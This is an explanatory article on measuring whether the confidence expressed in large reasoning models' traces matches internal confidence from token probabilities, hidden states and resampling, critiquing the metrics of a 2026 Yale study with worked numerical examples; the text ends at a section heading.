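# Confidence expressed in the reasoning traces of large reasoning models, and how it compares with token probabilities, hidden states and sampled consistency

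## What it means for a reasoning trace to express confidence faithfully

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are two examples with openly available weights. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words of trial, checking and correction, while the answer is a single number. Researchers usually split a trace into steps, most often at the blank lines between paragraphs.

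Like other language models, a reasoning model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one from that distribution. The computation runs through many layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Someone reading a trace normally sees only wording such as "clearly", "hmm, maybe" or "wait, that can't be right", and not the probabilities or hidden states.

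Users routinely take a reasoning trace as evidence of deliberation, competence and confidence, according to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, Yale University, 2026). The confidence expressed in the trace may not match anything measurable inside the model, and checking whether it does requires some definitions first.

### Sounding sure, being sure and being right

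Decisiveness is how sure a passage sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. Internal confidence is how sure the model is by some measure other than its wording, such as how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Accuracy is how often the answers are correct. Factual calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 60 per cent of the claims made at 60 per cent confidence should be true. Faithful calibration is agreement between decisiveness and internal confidence, whether or not the claims are true.

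A model's wording can be factually calibrated without faithfully expressing its internal confidence. Suppose a model answers ten questions and puts "probably" in front of every answer, and readers take "probably" to mean 60 per cent sure. Six answers are right, so the wording is factually calibrated. The model is then asked each question twenty more times. On five questions it gives the same answer every time, an internal confidence of 1.0, and all five answers are right. On the other five it repeats its original answer in only four of the twenty samples, an internal confidence of 0.2, and one of those answers is right. "Probably" therefore understates the model's internal confidence by 0.4 on the first five questions and overstates it by 0.4 on the rest. Readers can't tell from the wording which answers to check, although repeated sampling would have shown them.

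A false answer can still express confidence faithfully. In a thought experiment from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), a model has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels and gives the same wrong answer in every sample, without hedging. Its decisiveness and internal confidence are both at their maximum, so they match. Adding "but I'm really not sure" would improve the factual calibration but misreport the model's internal state. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge can remove them.

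The argument for faithfulness as a target is that models are bad at what factual calibration requires. To hedge each answer according to its chance of being right, a model has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Where it can't, it would have to hedge them all equally, and the hedges would carry no information. Internal confidence, by contrast, is a property of the model itself, so in principle the model can always express it. The 2026 paper quantifies the difficulty of factual calibration using AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing. Published values on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation at 0.71, a developer who cut the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by having the model decline doubtful questions would lose 52 per cent of the correct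 answers.

That is a fair argument, but a patient or a client wants to know whether the answer is right, and a model that faithfully expresses high confidence in a wrong answer still misleads them. Faithful wording is more useful to a reader when the model's internal confidence more closely tracks the accuracy of its answers.

### The definition, worked on one answer

Yona and colleagues treat a response as a list of assertions, A₁ to Aₙ. Each assertion has a decisiveness, dec, and an internal confidence, conf, both between 0 and 1. They define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give to the assertion being true, judging by the response alone. Faithfulness is then 1 minus the mean absolute gap:

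faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

An invented answer about a railway bridge makes three assertions: "The Forth Bridge is in Scotland. It probably opened in 1890. It cost £3.2 million." In this example, twenty further samples contradict the assertions at the rates below.

| Assertion | Decisiveness | Samples that contradict it | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is in Scotland | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
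| It probably opened in 1890 | 0.7 | 1 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| It cost £3.2 million | 1.0 | 13 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The mean gap is 0.30, so the faithfulness is 0.70. The formula penalises the unnecessary hedge on the opening date and the missing hedge on the cost in the same way. It does not take into account what the bridge really cost.

In the same example, the score rises to 0.77 if the model drops the word "probably" and states everything flatly. This is the mean of the three internal confidences, because a response with decisiveness 1 throughout always scores its own average confidence. Over a whole dataset, the score therefore overstates the faithfulness of any model that is usually confident. Yona and colleagues correct for this with conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin,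 and average the bins with equal weight. A model that is always decisive then scores close to 1 in the top bin and close to 0 in the bottom one. Its overall score is 0.5, which they use as the baseline.

A model can score higher than that even if its wording ignores its internal confidence. If it phrased every answer at a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap between decisiveness and confidence would average 0.25 across the confidence scale, and its cMFG would be 0.75. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 can therefore come from hedging every answer equally as well as from hedging more when confidence is lower, so it means little without the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

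### How researchers measured internal confidence in short answers

The contradiction counts in the table follow the method of Yona and colleagues. For each factual question, they took the model's answer and sampled twenty more. They used a second language model, Google's Gemini Ultra, as a judge to extract the assertion from each sample and decide whether it contradicted the original answer. Internal confidence is 1 minus the share of samples that contradict it. They tested for contradiction rather than equivalence because answers can differ without conflicting. If a model answers "Honolulu, Hawaii" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half, the difference doesn't indicate uncertainty about where Obama was born. On 100 examples, the judge's scores correlated at 0.97 with scores from the researchers' own labels.

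This works for an answer that makes a single assertion. Longer answers vary in what they mention and in what order, so *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) changes the procedure. (The paper's prompting method is also called MetaFaith.) A judge model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, extracts every assertion from the original response, then decides whether each of twenty sampled responses, taken as a whole, supports that assertion. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and "not applicable" as 0.5. Internal confidence is 1 minus the average. An assertion that ten samples support and ten never mention therefore scores 0.75, although no sample contradicts it.

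A judge model also scores decisiveness, and the 2024 study looks less reliable on this measure. Liu and colleagues rewrote 300 answers to include a hedge in each, then compared the judge's scores with survey data on how sure people think each hedge sounds. The correlation was 0.665 with their own scoring set-up but 0.210 with the 2024 study's, so that study's finer distinctions between hedges deserve some caution. Its main result does not depend on those distinctions, because the models produced no hedges at all with an ordinary prompt.

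That study tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With the ordinary prompt, cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised the highest score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on questions about obscure people and works. With the same instruction, it scored only 0.59 on questions that real users had typed into a search engine. Even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and they stated some inconsistent answers without hedging.

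Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets and got similar results. Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompts didn't ask for hedges, and from 0.50 to 0.62 when the researchers picked the best of several simple instructions for each dataset. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was between −0.22 and 0.23. In 2026, Yona and colleagues put current state-of-the-art models at 0.5 to 0.7.

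The MetaFaith experiments also support the distinction between faithful and factual calibration. Across datasets, Liu and colleagues correlated each model's cMFG with its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For nine of the 16 models, the correlation was within 0.25 of zero. For the three 8-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3, an open model family, it was 0.46 to 0.58, so those models tended to be more faithful on datasets where their confidence matched accuracy less well. Methods built to improve factual calibration did not reliably improve faithfulness. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities with one fitted number, changed cMFG by −0.04 to +0.09. A prompting method that has the model list facts and reflect on them before answering cut GPT-4o-Mini's cMFG on one dataset from 0.57 to 0.21.

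A model's hedges could be informative if it used them consistently, even in its own way. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was 0.9, a reader who knew this could translate the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. They computed the average internal confidence behind each hedge on one set of questions and used it to predict the confidence behind the same hedge on another. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets, where most hedges were already close together on the confidence scale. The hedges therefore have roughly consistent meanings for each model, but these shift with the subject, so a reader could not rely on them.

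All these results use repeated sampling to measure internal confidence. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because the literature supports it and partly because other measures, such as the probability of the whole output, had matched decisiveness poorly in their early trials. If those other measures agree less with the wording, even the low scores above may be higher than many other measures would give.

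### Why the method fails on long traces

Gani and colleagues list several reasons why this procedure does not work for a reasoning trace, where it would mean sampling the trace twenty times and checking each assertion against the samples.

The unit of comparison is unclear in a reasoning trace. A short answer such as "August 1961" is a single assertion with clear boundaries, but a trace contains half-finished calculations, questions the model goes on to answer, and remarks like "let me check that again" that make no claim about the problem. Splitting the trace at blank lines is a usable rule, but the resulting paragraphs can range from a passing remark to a whole derivation, and the breaks fall in different places each time the model writes a trace.

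Fresh samples also take different routes. Suppose the problem is to count certain pairs of numbers. The original trace subtracts the forbidden pairs from the total, and its ninth step is "so 36 pairs remain". Another sample works through the cases one by one and never reaches that step, so a judge can only mark the step as not applicable. Under the MetaFaith scoring, twenty such verdicts give an internal confidence of 0.5, regardless of what the model would have done after the first eight steps of the original trace.

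Steps also differ in how much they affect the answer. The choice of a formula in step four may determine it, while steps five to eight are routine algebra. Averaging over assertions is tolerable when a response has two or three of them, but in a trace of sixty steps, filler and routine steps can outnumber the few that determine the result and so dominate the average.

The greatest difficulty is that later steps depend on earlier ones. Step 30 may follow almost automatically from step 29, even though both depend on a guess made at step 4. The model's confidence in step 30 is then high given all the earlier steps, but low given only the question. With a short factual answer, it rarely matters which of these two confidences is meant. In a trace, whether the wording of a sentence like "so the answer is clearly 12" is faithful depends on which one it should express.

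Gani and colleagues keep the idea of the 2024 definition and move it from assertions to steps. For a step sᵢ with decisiveness D and internal confidence C,

F(sᵢ) = 1 − |D(sᵢ) − C(sᵢ)|

and the faithfulness of a trace is the average of F over all the steps for which they have an estimate of C. The order of operations matters. Take a trace of two steps, one that sounds sure (0.9) where internal confidence is low (0.3), and one that sounds doubtful (0.3) where it is high (0.9). Average decisiveness and average confidence are both 0.6, so a comparison of averages would find perfect agreement. Step by step, the gap is 0.6 each time and the faithfulness only 0.4.

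Scoring a trace step by step does not account for some steps mattering more than others, since every scored step counts equally. It also does not specify how to obtain C. The Yale study estimates C in three ways: from token probabilities, from token probabilities filtered through hidden states, and from repeated samples of a single step.

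## How the Yale study scores wording, token probabilities and hidden states

In June 2026, Gani and colleagues used a judge model to score the wording of each step. Of their three scores for internal confidence, only DeepConf uses token probabilities alone, and only RCC also uses hidden states. Faithfulness depends on the absolute gap between wording and confidence, so a confidence score that is consistently 0.2 too high would make the model appear to hedge too much.

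### Models, datasets and steps

The study covers seven models with openly available weights. The method requires open weights because RCC uses a model's hidden states and DeepConf uses its token probabilities. Only two of the seven have results for all the datasets and all three confidence scores.

| Model | What it is | Datasets | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | A small Qwen3 model trained on traces from the full DeepSeek-R1 | All five | All three |
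| QwQ-32B | A reasoning model trained on examples and by reinforcement learning | All five | All three |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The full 671-billion-parameter model, in compressed form | HLE, SuperGPQA | DeepConf |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Two ordinary instruction-following models | AIME, SuperGPQA | DeepConf, RCC |
| Llama-3.1-Synthetic-1, Qwen2.5-Synthetic-1 | The same two after further training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces | AIME, SuperGPQA | DeepConf, RCC |

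An eighth model, Qwen3-8B, is compared only once, with DeepSeek-R1-8B. Both fully tested models belong to the Qwen family or build on it, and all seven date from 2025 or earlier. The comparisons of the three confidence scores therefore use a narrow sample of reasoning models.

The study uses five datasets. AIME consists of 933 problems from an American mathematics competition, set between 1983 and 2024. MuSR has 756 questions about short stories, and a typical one asks where a character would look for an object that someone else has moved. The other three datasets contribute 1,000 questions each. SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions, mostly scientific, and the researchers use its hard subset. HLE is a collection of expert questions from many fields. From LegalBench, the researchers pool several kinds of legal task, such as spotting issues and applying a rule to a case. With an ordinary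 prompt, QwQ-32B answers 87 per cent of the AIME problems correctly but only 11 per cent of HLE.

The researchers split the text in each model's thinking section at blank lines. The two instruction-following models have no thinking section, so the researchers use their whole visible response as the trace. Each model can write up to 20,380 tokens per question. On AIME, HLE and SuperGPQA, many of DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces end close to this limit, so some of them probably stop before the model has finished reasoning.

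### Scoring how sure a step sounds

The judge, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, rates how assertive a text is from 0 to 1, with instructions to pay special attention to hedges. Its prompt includes eleven rated examples. "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" has a rating of 0.689, a statement that the odds are "about even" has 0.506, and "The answer is 100" has 1.0. The judge receives twenty texts at a time to reduce cost. It rates each step as a whole because Gani and colleagues are studying the reasoning itself, not the facts it mentions.

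Assertiveness in this sense differs somewhat from the degree of belief a reader would take from the text. One rated example says there is "little chance" that anyone other than a certain Peruvian novelist directed *Mata*. A reader would conclude that the novelist very probably directed it, yet the rating is 0.129, almost exactly the value that a prompt elsewhere in the study gives for the phrase "little chance" on its own. A judge that follows this example could give a low score to a step such as "it's highly unlikely that x is negative", even though the step confidently rules something out.

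Questions raise a similar problem. Another example, two questions from an online debate beginning "Are you open to changing your view?", has a rating of 0.011. Reasoning traces contain many questions, such as "What if n is even?", that introduce the next calculation without making a claim. If the judge scores these close to zero, a trace full of them will look extremely doubtful even where the model shows no sign of doubt. The study does not report how often the judge makes either kind of error.

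The study does compare the judge with human ratings on two other kinds of text. For short texts, the researchers used the same kind of test as MetaFaith, with 300 hedged answers and survey ratings of the hedges. The judge's scores correlated with the survey ratings at 0.884 (Pearson's correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), compared with 0.665 for MetaFaith's judge. The newer judge is clearly better at ranking hedges, although its prompt makes this test easier. Four of the prompt's rated examples contain common hedges with what appear to be survey values, and the instructions rank several more, so the test partly measures whether Gemini can apply a scale it has just been given.

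On long texts the correlation was only 0.629. These texts came from *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which drew on five sources: persuasive arguments, comments on a Canadian newspaper's articles, posts from a Reddit debating forum, a Llama model's assessments of political claims, and scientific writing. Fourteen people rated the texts for assertiveness. Each person's ratings typically correlated with the average at about 0.7, so the judge performs only a little worse than a typical human coder. Much of the drop from 0.884 is probably due to the length of the texts. A long passage may be firm on one point and tentative on another, and people disagree about how to weigh them, whereas a short answer has only one hedge to rate.

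Many steps in a reasoning trace are mixed in the same way. A single paragraph may contain a derivation, doubts about the result and a decision to accept it. The long-text figure is therefore the better guide to how well the judge scores traces, but it is still indirect, because neither test included a reasoning trace.

On long texts, the judge's mean squared error was 0.0379, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.19. Random errors of that size largely cancel when the researchers average decisiveness over sixty steps, but not in the faithfulness score, which takes the absolute gap at each step before averaging.

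Some of the shortfall from a perfect faithfulness score can come from the judge's errors and not from the model. If a trace's wording matched its internal confidence perfectly at every step, and the judge's errors followed a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 0.19, the average gap would be about 0.16 and the measured faithfulness about 0.84. With the smaller errors from the short-answer test, measured faithfulness would be about 0.89. The effect shrinks where the real gap is much larger than the judge's error, because errors in opposite directions then offset each other.

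### DeepConf: how peaked the next-token distribution is

DeepConf starts from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. At position i it takes the k most probable tokens and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

C(i) = −(1/k) · Σ log Pᵢ(j), summed over j = 1 to k

A higher score means more confidence. The most probable token usually contributes very little to the average, so the score depends mainly on the runners-up. When the model puts nearly all the probability on one token, the runners-up have tiny probabilities, and their large negative logarithms raise the average.

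Gani and colleagues set k to 5. They average the score over all tokens in a step, divide by 8, and cap the result at 1. The table gives the result, calculated with natural logarithms, for a step in which every position has the same distribution.

| Probabilities of the top five tokens | Average negative log | Divided by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for each | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| 0.96, and 0.01 for each of the other four | 3.69 | 0.46 |
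| 0.9996, and 0.0001 for each of the other four | 7.37 | 0.92 |

In the second row the model gives the leading token a probability of 96 per cent, but the score is only 0.46. A text with a decisiveness of 0.46 would sound slightly less sure than "about even". In the third row the leading token's probability rises by less than four percentage points, but the score doubles because the probabilities of the other four tokens fall by a factor of 100. The score therefore measures how peaked the distribution is, and a value of 0.46 does not mean that the model is 46 per cent sure.

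The score can even be higher when the model is less certain. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, each of the top five has a probability of 0.01 and the score is 0.58, which is higher than in the 96 per cent case. Distributions this flat should be rare in a fluent trace. The Yale paper limits its interpretation of the score to "the regime targeted by DeepConf", in which a few candidates hold most of the probability.

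The divisor causes a more practical difficulty, because changing it changes how faithful a step appears even when the model and the text stay the same. The researchers chose 8 after looking at the range of scores in preliminary runs. Suppose a step has a decisiveness of 0.7 and an average negative log of 5.6. Dividing by 8 gives a confidence of 0.70, so the step is perfectly faithful. Dividing by 10 would give 0.56 and a gap of 0.14, and dividing by 6 would give 0.93 and a gap of 0.23.

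The absolute gap between decisiveness and DeepConf therefore depends partly on a chosen constant. The constant does not affect whether the two scores rise and fall together, except where the cap at 1 makes different scores equal. For DeepConf, a rank correlation with decisiveness is thus stronger evidence than a faithfulness score. The researchers acknowledge that their scaling may blur differences between very confident steps.

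*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to improve majority voting, in which a model writes many traces for one problem and the most common final answer wins. DeepConf discards the less confident traces and weights the remaining votes in proportion to their confidence. This use did not require a fixed scale, because only the relative scores of traces for the same problem matter. Multiplying every score by a constant would leave the winner unchanged.

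Ordinary voting over 512 traces per problem from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 97.0 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems. When Fu and colleagues kept only the tenth of traces with the most confident endings, accuracy rose to 99.9 per cent. Another version, which stops a trace as soon as its confidence falls below a threshold, used 84.7 per cent fewer tokens on the same problems with no loss of accuracy. But filtering by confidence can also favour wrong traces. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, keeping the most confident tenth reduced the model's accuracy from 92.9 to 88.9 per cent.

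These results depended on particular parts of a trace. Fu and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens can hide a short passage where the reasoning breaks down, so they also scored the least confident stretches and the last 2,048 tokens separately. The Yale study scores each step separately, which preserves some of this detail, but then gives all steps equal weight. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from only the sequence of DeepConf scores, and found that the scores near the end of the trace were generally the most informative.

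DeepConf's score also doesn't depend on which token the model writes. If the software draws one of the 0.01 tokens in the second row of the table, the score for that position is still 0.46. A score based on the probabilities of the written tokens would reflect the improbable choice. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, for instance, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure confidence as the average probability of the least probable tenth of the tokens in a trace. They exclude the rest because many tokens are generic and easy to predict whether or not the reasoning is sound.

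Even this more selective measure worked well for some models and badly for others. Pathak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 100. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average rating rose from 85.7 in the more confident half of the traces to 88.5 in the most confident tenth. For Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, the average fell from 81.5 to 69.7, although 79.3 per cent of the answers in that tenth were correct. Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is to the model, and predictable text can include poor reasoning.

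Fu and colleagues observed that DeepConf scores drop around words such as "wait" and "however", and a judge of decisiveness is likely to treat the same words as signs of doubt. Some of the agreement between DeepConf and decisiveness may therefore come from these few words. That agreement need not be spurious, since the model may write "wait" precisely when it is uncertain how to continue. But the overlap makes DeepConf a less independent check on wording than one might expect of a score based on the model's probabilities.

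### RCC: token probabilities filtered through hidden states

DeepConf and other token scores can be high at a late step that depends on a doubtful earlier one. Mao and Venkat (2026) try to correct for this with Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC), which links each step to the one before it and carries earlier confidence forward.

In the Yale version, the researchers run each finished trace through the model again and collect the hidden states from its final layer. Let E₍ᵢ₋₁₎ be the matrix of hidden states for the previous step, with one row per token, and Eᵢ the matrix for the current step. Each hidden state has d numbers. The calculation for step i is then:

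1. Similarity: A = E₍ᵢ₋₁₎ · Eᵢᵀ / √d. Each entry measures how similar one token of the previous step is to one token of the current step.
2. Filter: a softmax turns each row of A into positive weights that add up to 1. Weights of at least μ become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a matrix W of links.
3. Local confidence: r = W · c, where c lists the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote in the current step. The local confidence qᵢ is the average of the non-zero entries of r.
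4. Recurrence: p₁ = q₁, and after that pᵢ = δ · qᵢ + (1 − δ) · pᵢ₋₁. The value pᵢ is the RCC confidence for the step.

For the first step of a trace, the prompt takes the place of the previous step.

In a small example of the filter, the current step has three tokens, which the model wrote with probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.85. The previous step has four tokens, and the threshold μ is 0.5, the value Mao and Venkat use.

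| Token in the previous step | Weights on the three current tokens | Link kept | Entry in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | To the first token | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | To the second token | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | None | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | To the second token | 0.40 |

The local confidence is the average of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40, or 0.58. A plain average of the three token probabilities would be 0.73. The filter counts the improbable second token twice, because two tokens in the previous step are similar to it, and drops the third. It is meant to give weight to tokens that continue the argument and leave out filler.

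The threshold has a large effect on the result. The weights in each row add up to 1, so at most one can be above 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 links each earlier token to one current token or none. With a lower threshold, a row can keep several links, and its entry in r is then a sum of probabilities that can exceed 1, which makes no sense as a confidence. Gani and colleagues do not state which threshold they used, so readers cannot reproduce their RCC scores from the paper alone.

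The study sets δ to 0.4, so each new RCC score is 40 per cent local confidence and 60 per cent the previous RCC score. One step with low confidence therefore lowers the score for several steps. If the RCC score is 0.9 and the next step has a local confidence of 0.5, the new score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. If local confidence then returns to 0.9, the RCC score rises only to 0.80 at the next step and 0.84 at the one after.

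However, RCC gives little weight to distant steps. A step's influence is multiplied by 0.6 with every later step, so after ten more steps it accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the score. The direct weight of step 4 in the score for step 30 is less than one in a million. RCC can therefore reflect doubt from a few neighbouring paragraphs, but it can't represent the dependence of a late conclusion on an early guess.

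The smoothing also affects what counts as faithful. Suppose local confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.5 at a doubtful step and the wording matches it exactly. The RCC score for that step is 0.74, so the formula gives a gap of 0.24. A model will therefore lose points under RCC if it expresses doubt exactly where its token probabilities fall, or if it returns to confident wording as soon as they recover. One could defend this by arguing that the wording should also reflect the confidence built up over earlier steps.

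Mao and Venkat built the method to estimate whether the final answer is right, a question of factual calibration. They tested it on mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance examination and on CLadder, a set of causal reasoning problems. With Qwen3-8B on the mathematics questions, the method's expected calibration error was 3.6 per cent, against 10.1 per cent for the best of six alternatives. With Google's Gemma3-12B on CLadder, however, one of the alternatives did better, with an error of 10.1 per cent against the method's 11.0 per cent.

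Mao and Venkat also found that the results depend on δ, which usually works best between 0.2 and 0.6, and they recommend tuning it carefully. The Yale study uses the middle of that range for every model and dataset. Mao and Venkat evaluated only the final value of RCC, so its good calibration on examination questions is limited evidence that it measures confidence well at each step of a much longer trace.

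RCC is an average of token probabilities, and the hidden states only determine which probabilities enter it and how often. The Yale paper's description of RCC as a "representation-based probe" that captures what the hidden states encode about a step is therefore too generous. If the hidden states contained a clear sign that the model had made a mistake, RCC would not detect it unless the sign happened to change which tokens were similar, so a mismatch between RCC and the wording can't show whether the wording agrees with everything the hidden states contain. A trained probe, by contrast, learns to predict a property such as correctness directly from the hidden states. Mao and Venkat count it as an advantage that their method needs no such training.

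DeepConf and RCC can still give quite different results for the same text. In one LegalBench example, QwQ-32B has to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overrules an earlier court decision. It correctly answers no after a fairly tentative trace with an average decisiveness of 0.565. The average confidence is similar under both methods, at 0.676 for DeepConf and 0.726 for RCC, but the faithfulness scores are further apart, at 0.870 and 0.747. Measured step by step, the average gap between wording and confidence is 0.13 with DeepConf and 0.25 with RCC.

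## Resampling steps from a shared prefix, and other controls for variation across traces

Sampling consistency, the third confidence score that Gani and colleagues use, is the share of repeated samples that agree with the original text. It is calculated from the sampled text alone, without token probabilities or hidden states. To apply it to long traces, the researchers resample one step at a time while holding the prompt and all earlier steps fixed, which is called prefix-conditioned resampling. The LegalBench trace has a confidence of 0.880 under sampling consistency, compared with 0.676 under DeepConf and 0.726 under RCC. Its tentative wording is the same in all three comparisons, so its faithfulness falls to 0.615 under sampling consistency.

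### Sampling one step again

To score a step, the researchers give the model the original question and its own trace up to that point, then sample ten continuations of up to 200 tokens each. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, judges whether each continuation is consistent with the original step. The step's internal confidence is the share of continuations judged consistent.

In the earlier problem of counting pairs, the ninth step of the trace might read "So clearly 36 pairs remain". The model generates ten new continuations from the end of step eight. Seven arrive at 36, two subtract incorrectly and arrive at 34, and one recounts the forbidden pairs and gets 31. The judge answers yes seven times, so the internal confidence is 0.7. If the wording has a decisiveness of 0.95, the gap is 0.25 and the step's faithfulness is 0.75.

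Gani and colleagues chose ten continuations because earlier work had found that number sufficient, but the score for a single step is still quite noisy. If 70 per cent of continuations would agree with the original step in the long run, an estimate from ten is off by 0.11 on average. Wording that matched the true rate exactly would then have an expected faithfulness of only 0.89, even with no error in the decisiveness score. DeepConf and RCC always give the same value for the same trace, so they don't have this source of error. If faithfulness is lower under sampling consistency than under the other two scores, some of the difference may be noise.

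The judge's task is also ambiguous. Its prompt asks whether an assertion is "consistent with the context above" and allows only yes or no. If the original step is "Let me check this with small numbers" and a continuation goes straight to the next calculation, the continuation doesn't contradict the step, but it doesn't repeat it either. A judge could reasonably answer either way. MetaFaith gave a middle score of 0.5 to samples that didn't address an assertion, but the Yale version has no middle score. The researchers report that the small judge performed about as well as Google's Gemini at a fraction of the cost, but they give no figures for the comparison.

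The 200-token limit makes it matter less where one step ends and the next begins. A continuation of that length can hold several short paragraphs, so the model can reach "36 pairs remain" in its second paragraph and still agree with the original. A step longer than 200 tokens can't reappear in full, but Gani and colleagues found the limit long enough for the large majority of traces.

The continuations also vary slightly more than the original traces would, because the researchers generated the traces at a temperature of 0.6 and the continuations at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the model's probabilities more even before the software draws a token. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the software picks the likelier one 91 per cent of the time at 0.6 and 85 per cent at 0.8. The extra variation probably lowers the confidence scores a little.

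### Twenty steps per trace

Scoring a step takes up to 2,000 tokens, so scoring every step in a 100-step trace could take 200,000 tokens, about ten times the maximum length of a trace. Gani and colleagues therefore score at most 20 steps per trace. They always include the first and last steps and sample the rest uniformly.

To check this limit, they scored up to 100 steps per trace in a larger run. They repeatedly picked 20 of those steps from each trace and recalculated the average confidence, the average faithfulness and cMFG\*, their score for a whole dataset. The results clustered tightly around the values from the larger run.

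This check is good evidence for averages over a dataset, but weak evidence for individual traces. Suppose the confidence of the steps within a trace has a standard deviation of 0.3. An average over 20 steps has a typical error of about 0.07, which is large for comparing the model's confidence in two traces. Over 1,000 traces these errors largely cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.002 in the overall average. The check would therefore probably have succeeded even if 20 steps estimated each trace's confidence rather poorly.

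### What a fixed prefix removes and what it hides

Holding the earlier steps fixed removes the variation that made whole traces hard to compare. In the counting problem, the first eight steps have already counted the forbidden pairs, so every continuation starts just before the subtraction and the judge can compare attempts at the same step. The method measures how sure the model is of that step, given everything it has written so far.

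But the model may have been unsure about the steps already in the prefix. Suppose it can solve a problem by method A, which gives 12, or method B, which gives 15. It picks either with equal chance in its first step and then proceeds without variation. One trace uses method A and has ten steps. When the researchers resample the first step, half the continuations choose A, so that step's confidence is 0.5. Every later step already has the choice of A in its prefix, so all its continuations agree and its confidence is 1.0. The average over the trace is 0.95, even though the model would reach 12 only half the time if it answered the question again from scratch.

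The difference follows from the rule for combining probabilities:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(prefix | question) · P(answer | question, prefix)

The sum runs over all the prefixes the model might have written. Whole-answer sampling estimates the left-hand side, which is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5 for the answer 12. Resampling the final step estimates only the last factor, for the one prefix the model did write. If the trace ends with "So the answer is definitely 12", that factor is 1, so the sentence gets a perfect faithfulness score.

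The limit of 20 steps can leave out the only step that shows uncertainty. If the model chooses its method in step 4 of a 60-step trace, a random selection includes that step only 31 per cent of the time. When the selection misses it, the average confidence for the trace is 1.0.

Conversely, if methods A and B both give 12, the model's answers agree every time, but the first step still has a confidence of 0.5. Sampling consistency therefore counts a harmless difference in method as uncertainty.

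Two traces for one MuSR question show how far the score can be from correctness. In the story, a logbook belongs in an aircraft's passenger cabin, but Emily moves it to the cockpit dashboard, and the question asks where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and wrongly chose the dashboard, with a sampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps and correctly chose the cabin, with a sampling confidence of 0.535. Gani and colleagues think the longer trace probably scored lower because it contains many intermediate moves that the model would not repeat exactly. QwQ-32B would probably make the same mistake from scratch, because its first step had only the question before it and all ten continuations of that step agreed. Agreement at step 100 of a long trace would not support the same inference, because those continuations all share the 99 steps before it.

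Whether it is a problem to hold the prefix fixed depends on the sentence being tested. After "2x = 8", readers will naturally take "so x = 4" to mean that x = 4 follows from the equation, so it would be out of place to hedge the step because the equation itself might be wrong. Confidence given the prefix is the right comparison for a step like that. But most readers will take a final line such as "the answer is definitely 12" as a statement about the original question, so how often the model would reach 12 from scratch is at least as relevant as its confidence given the prefix.

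### Sampling whole answers

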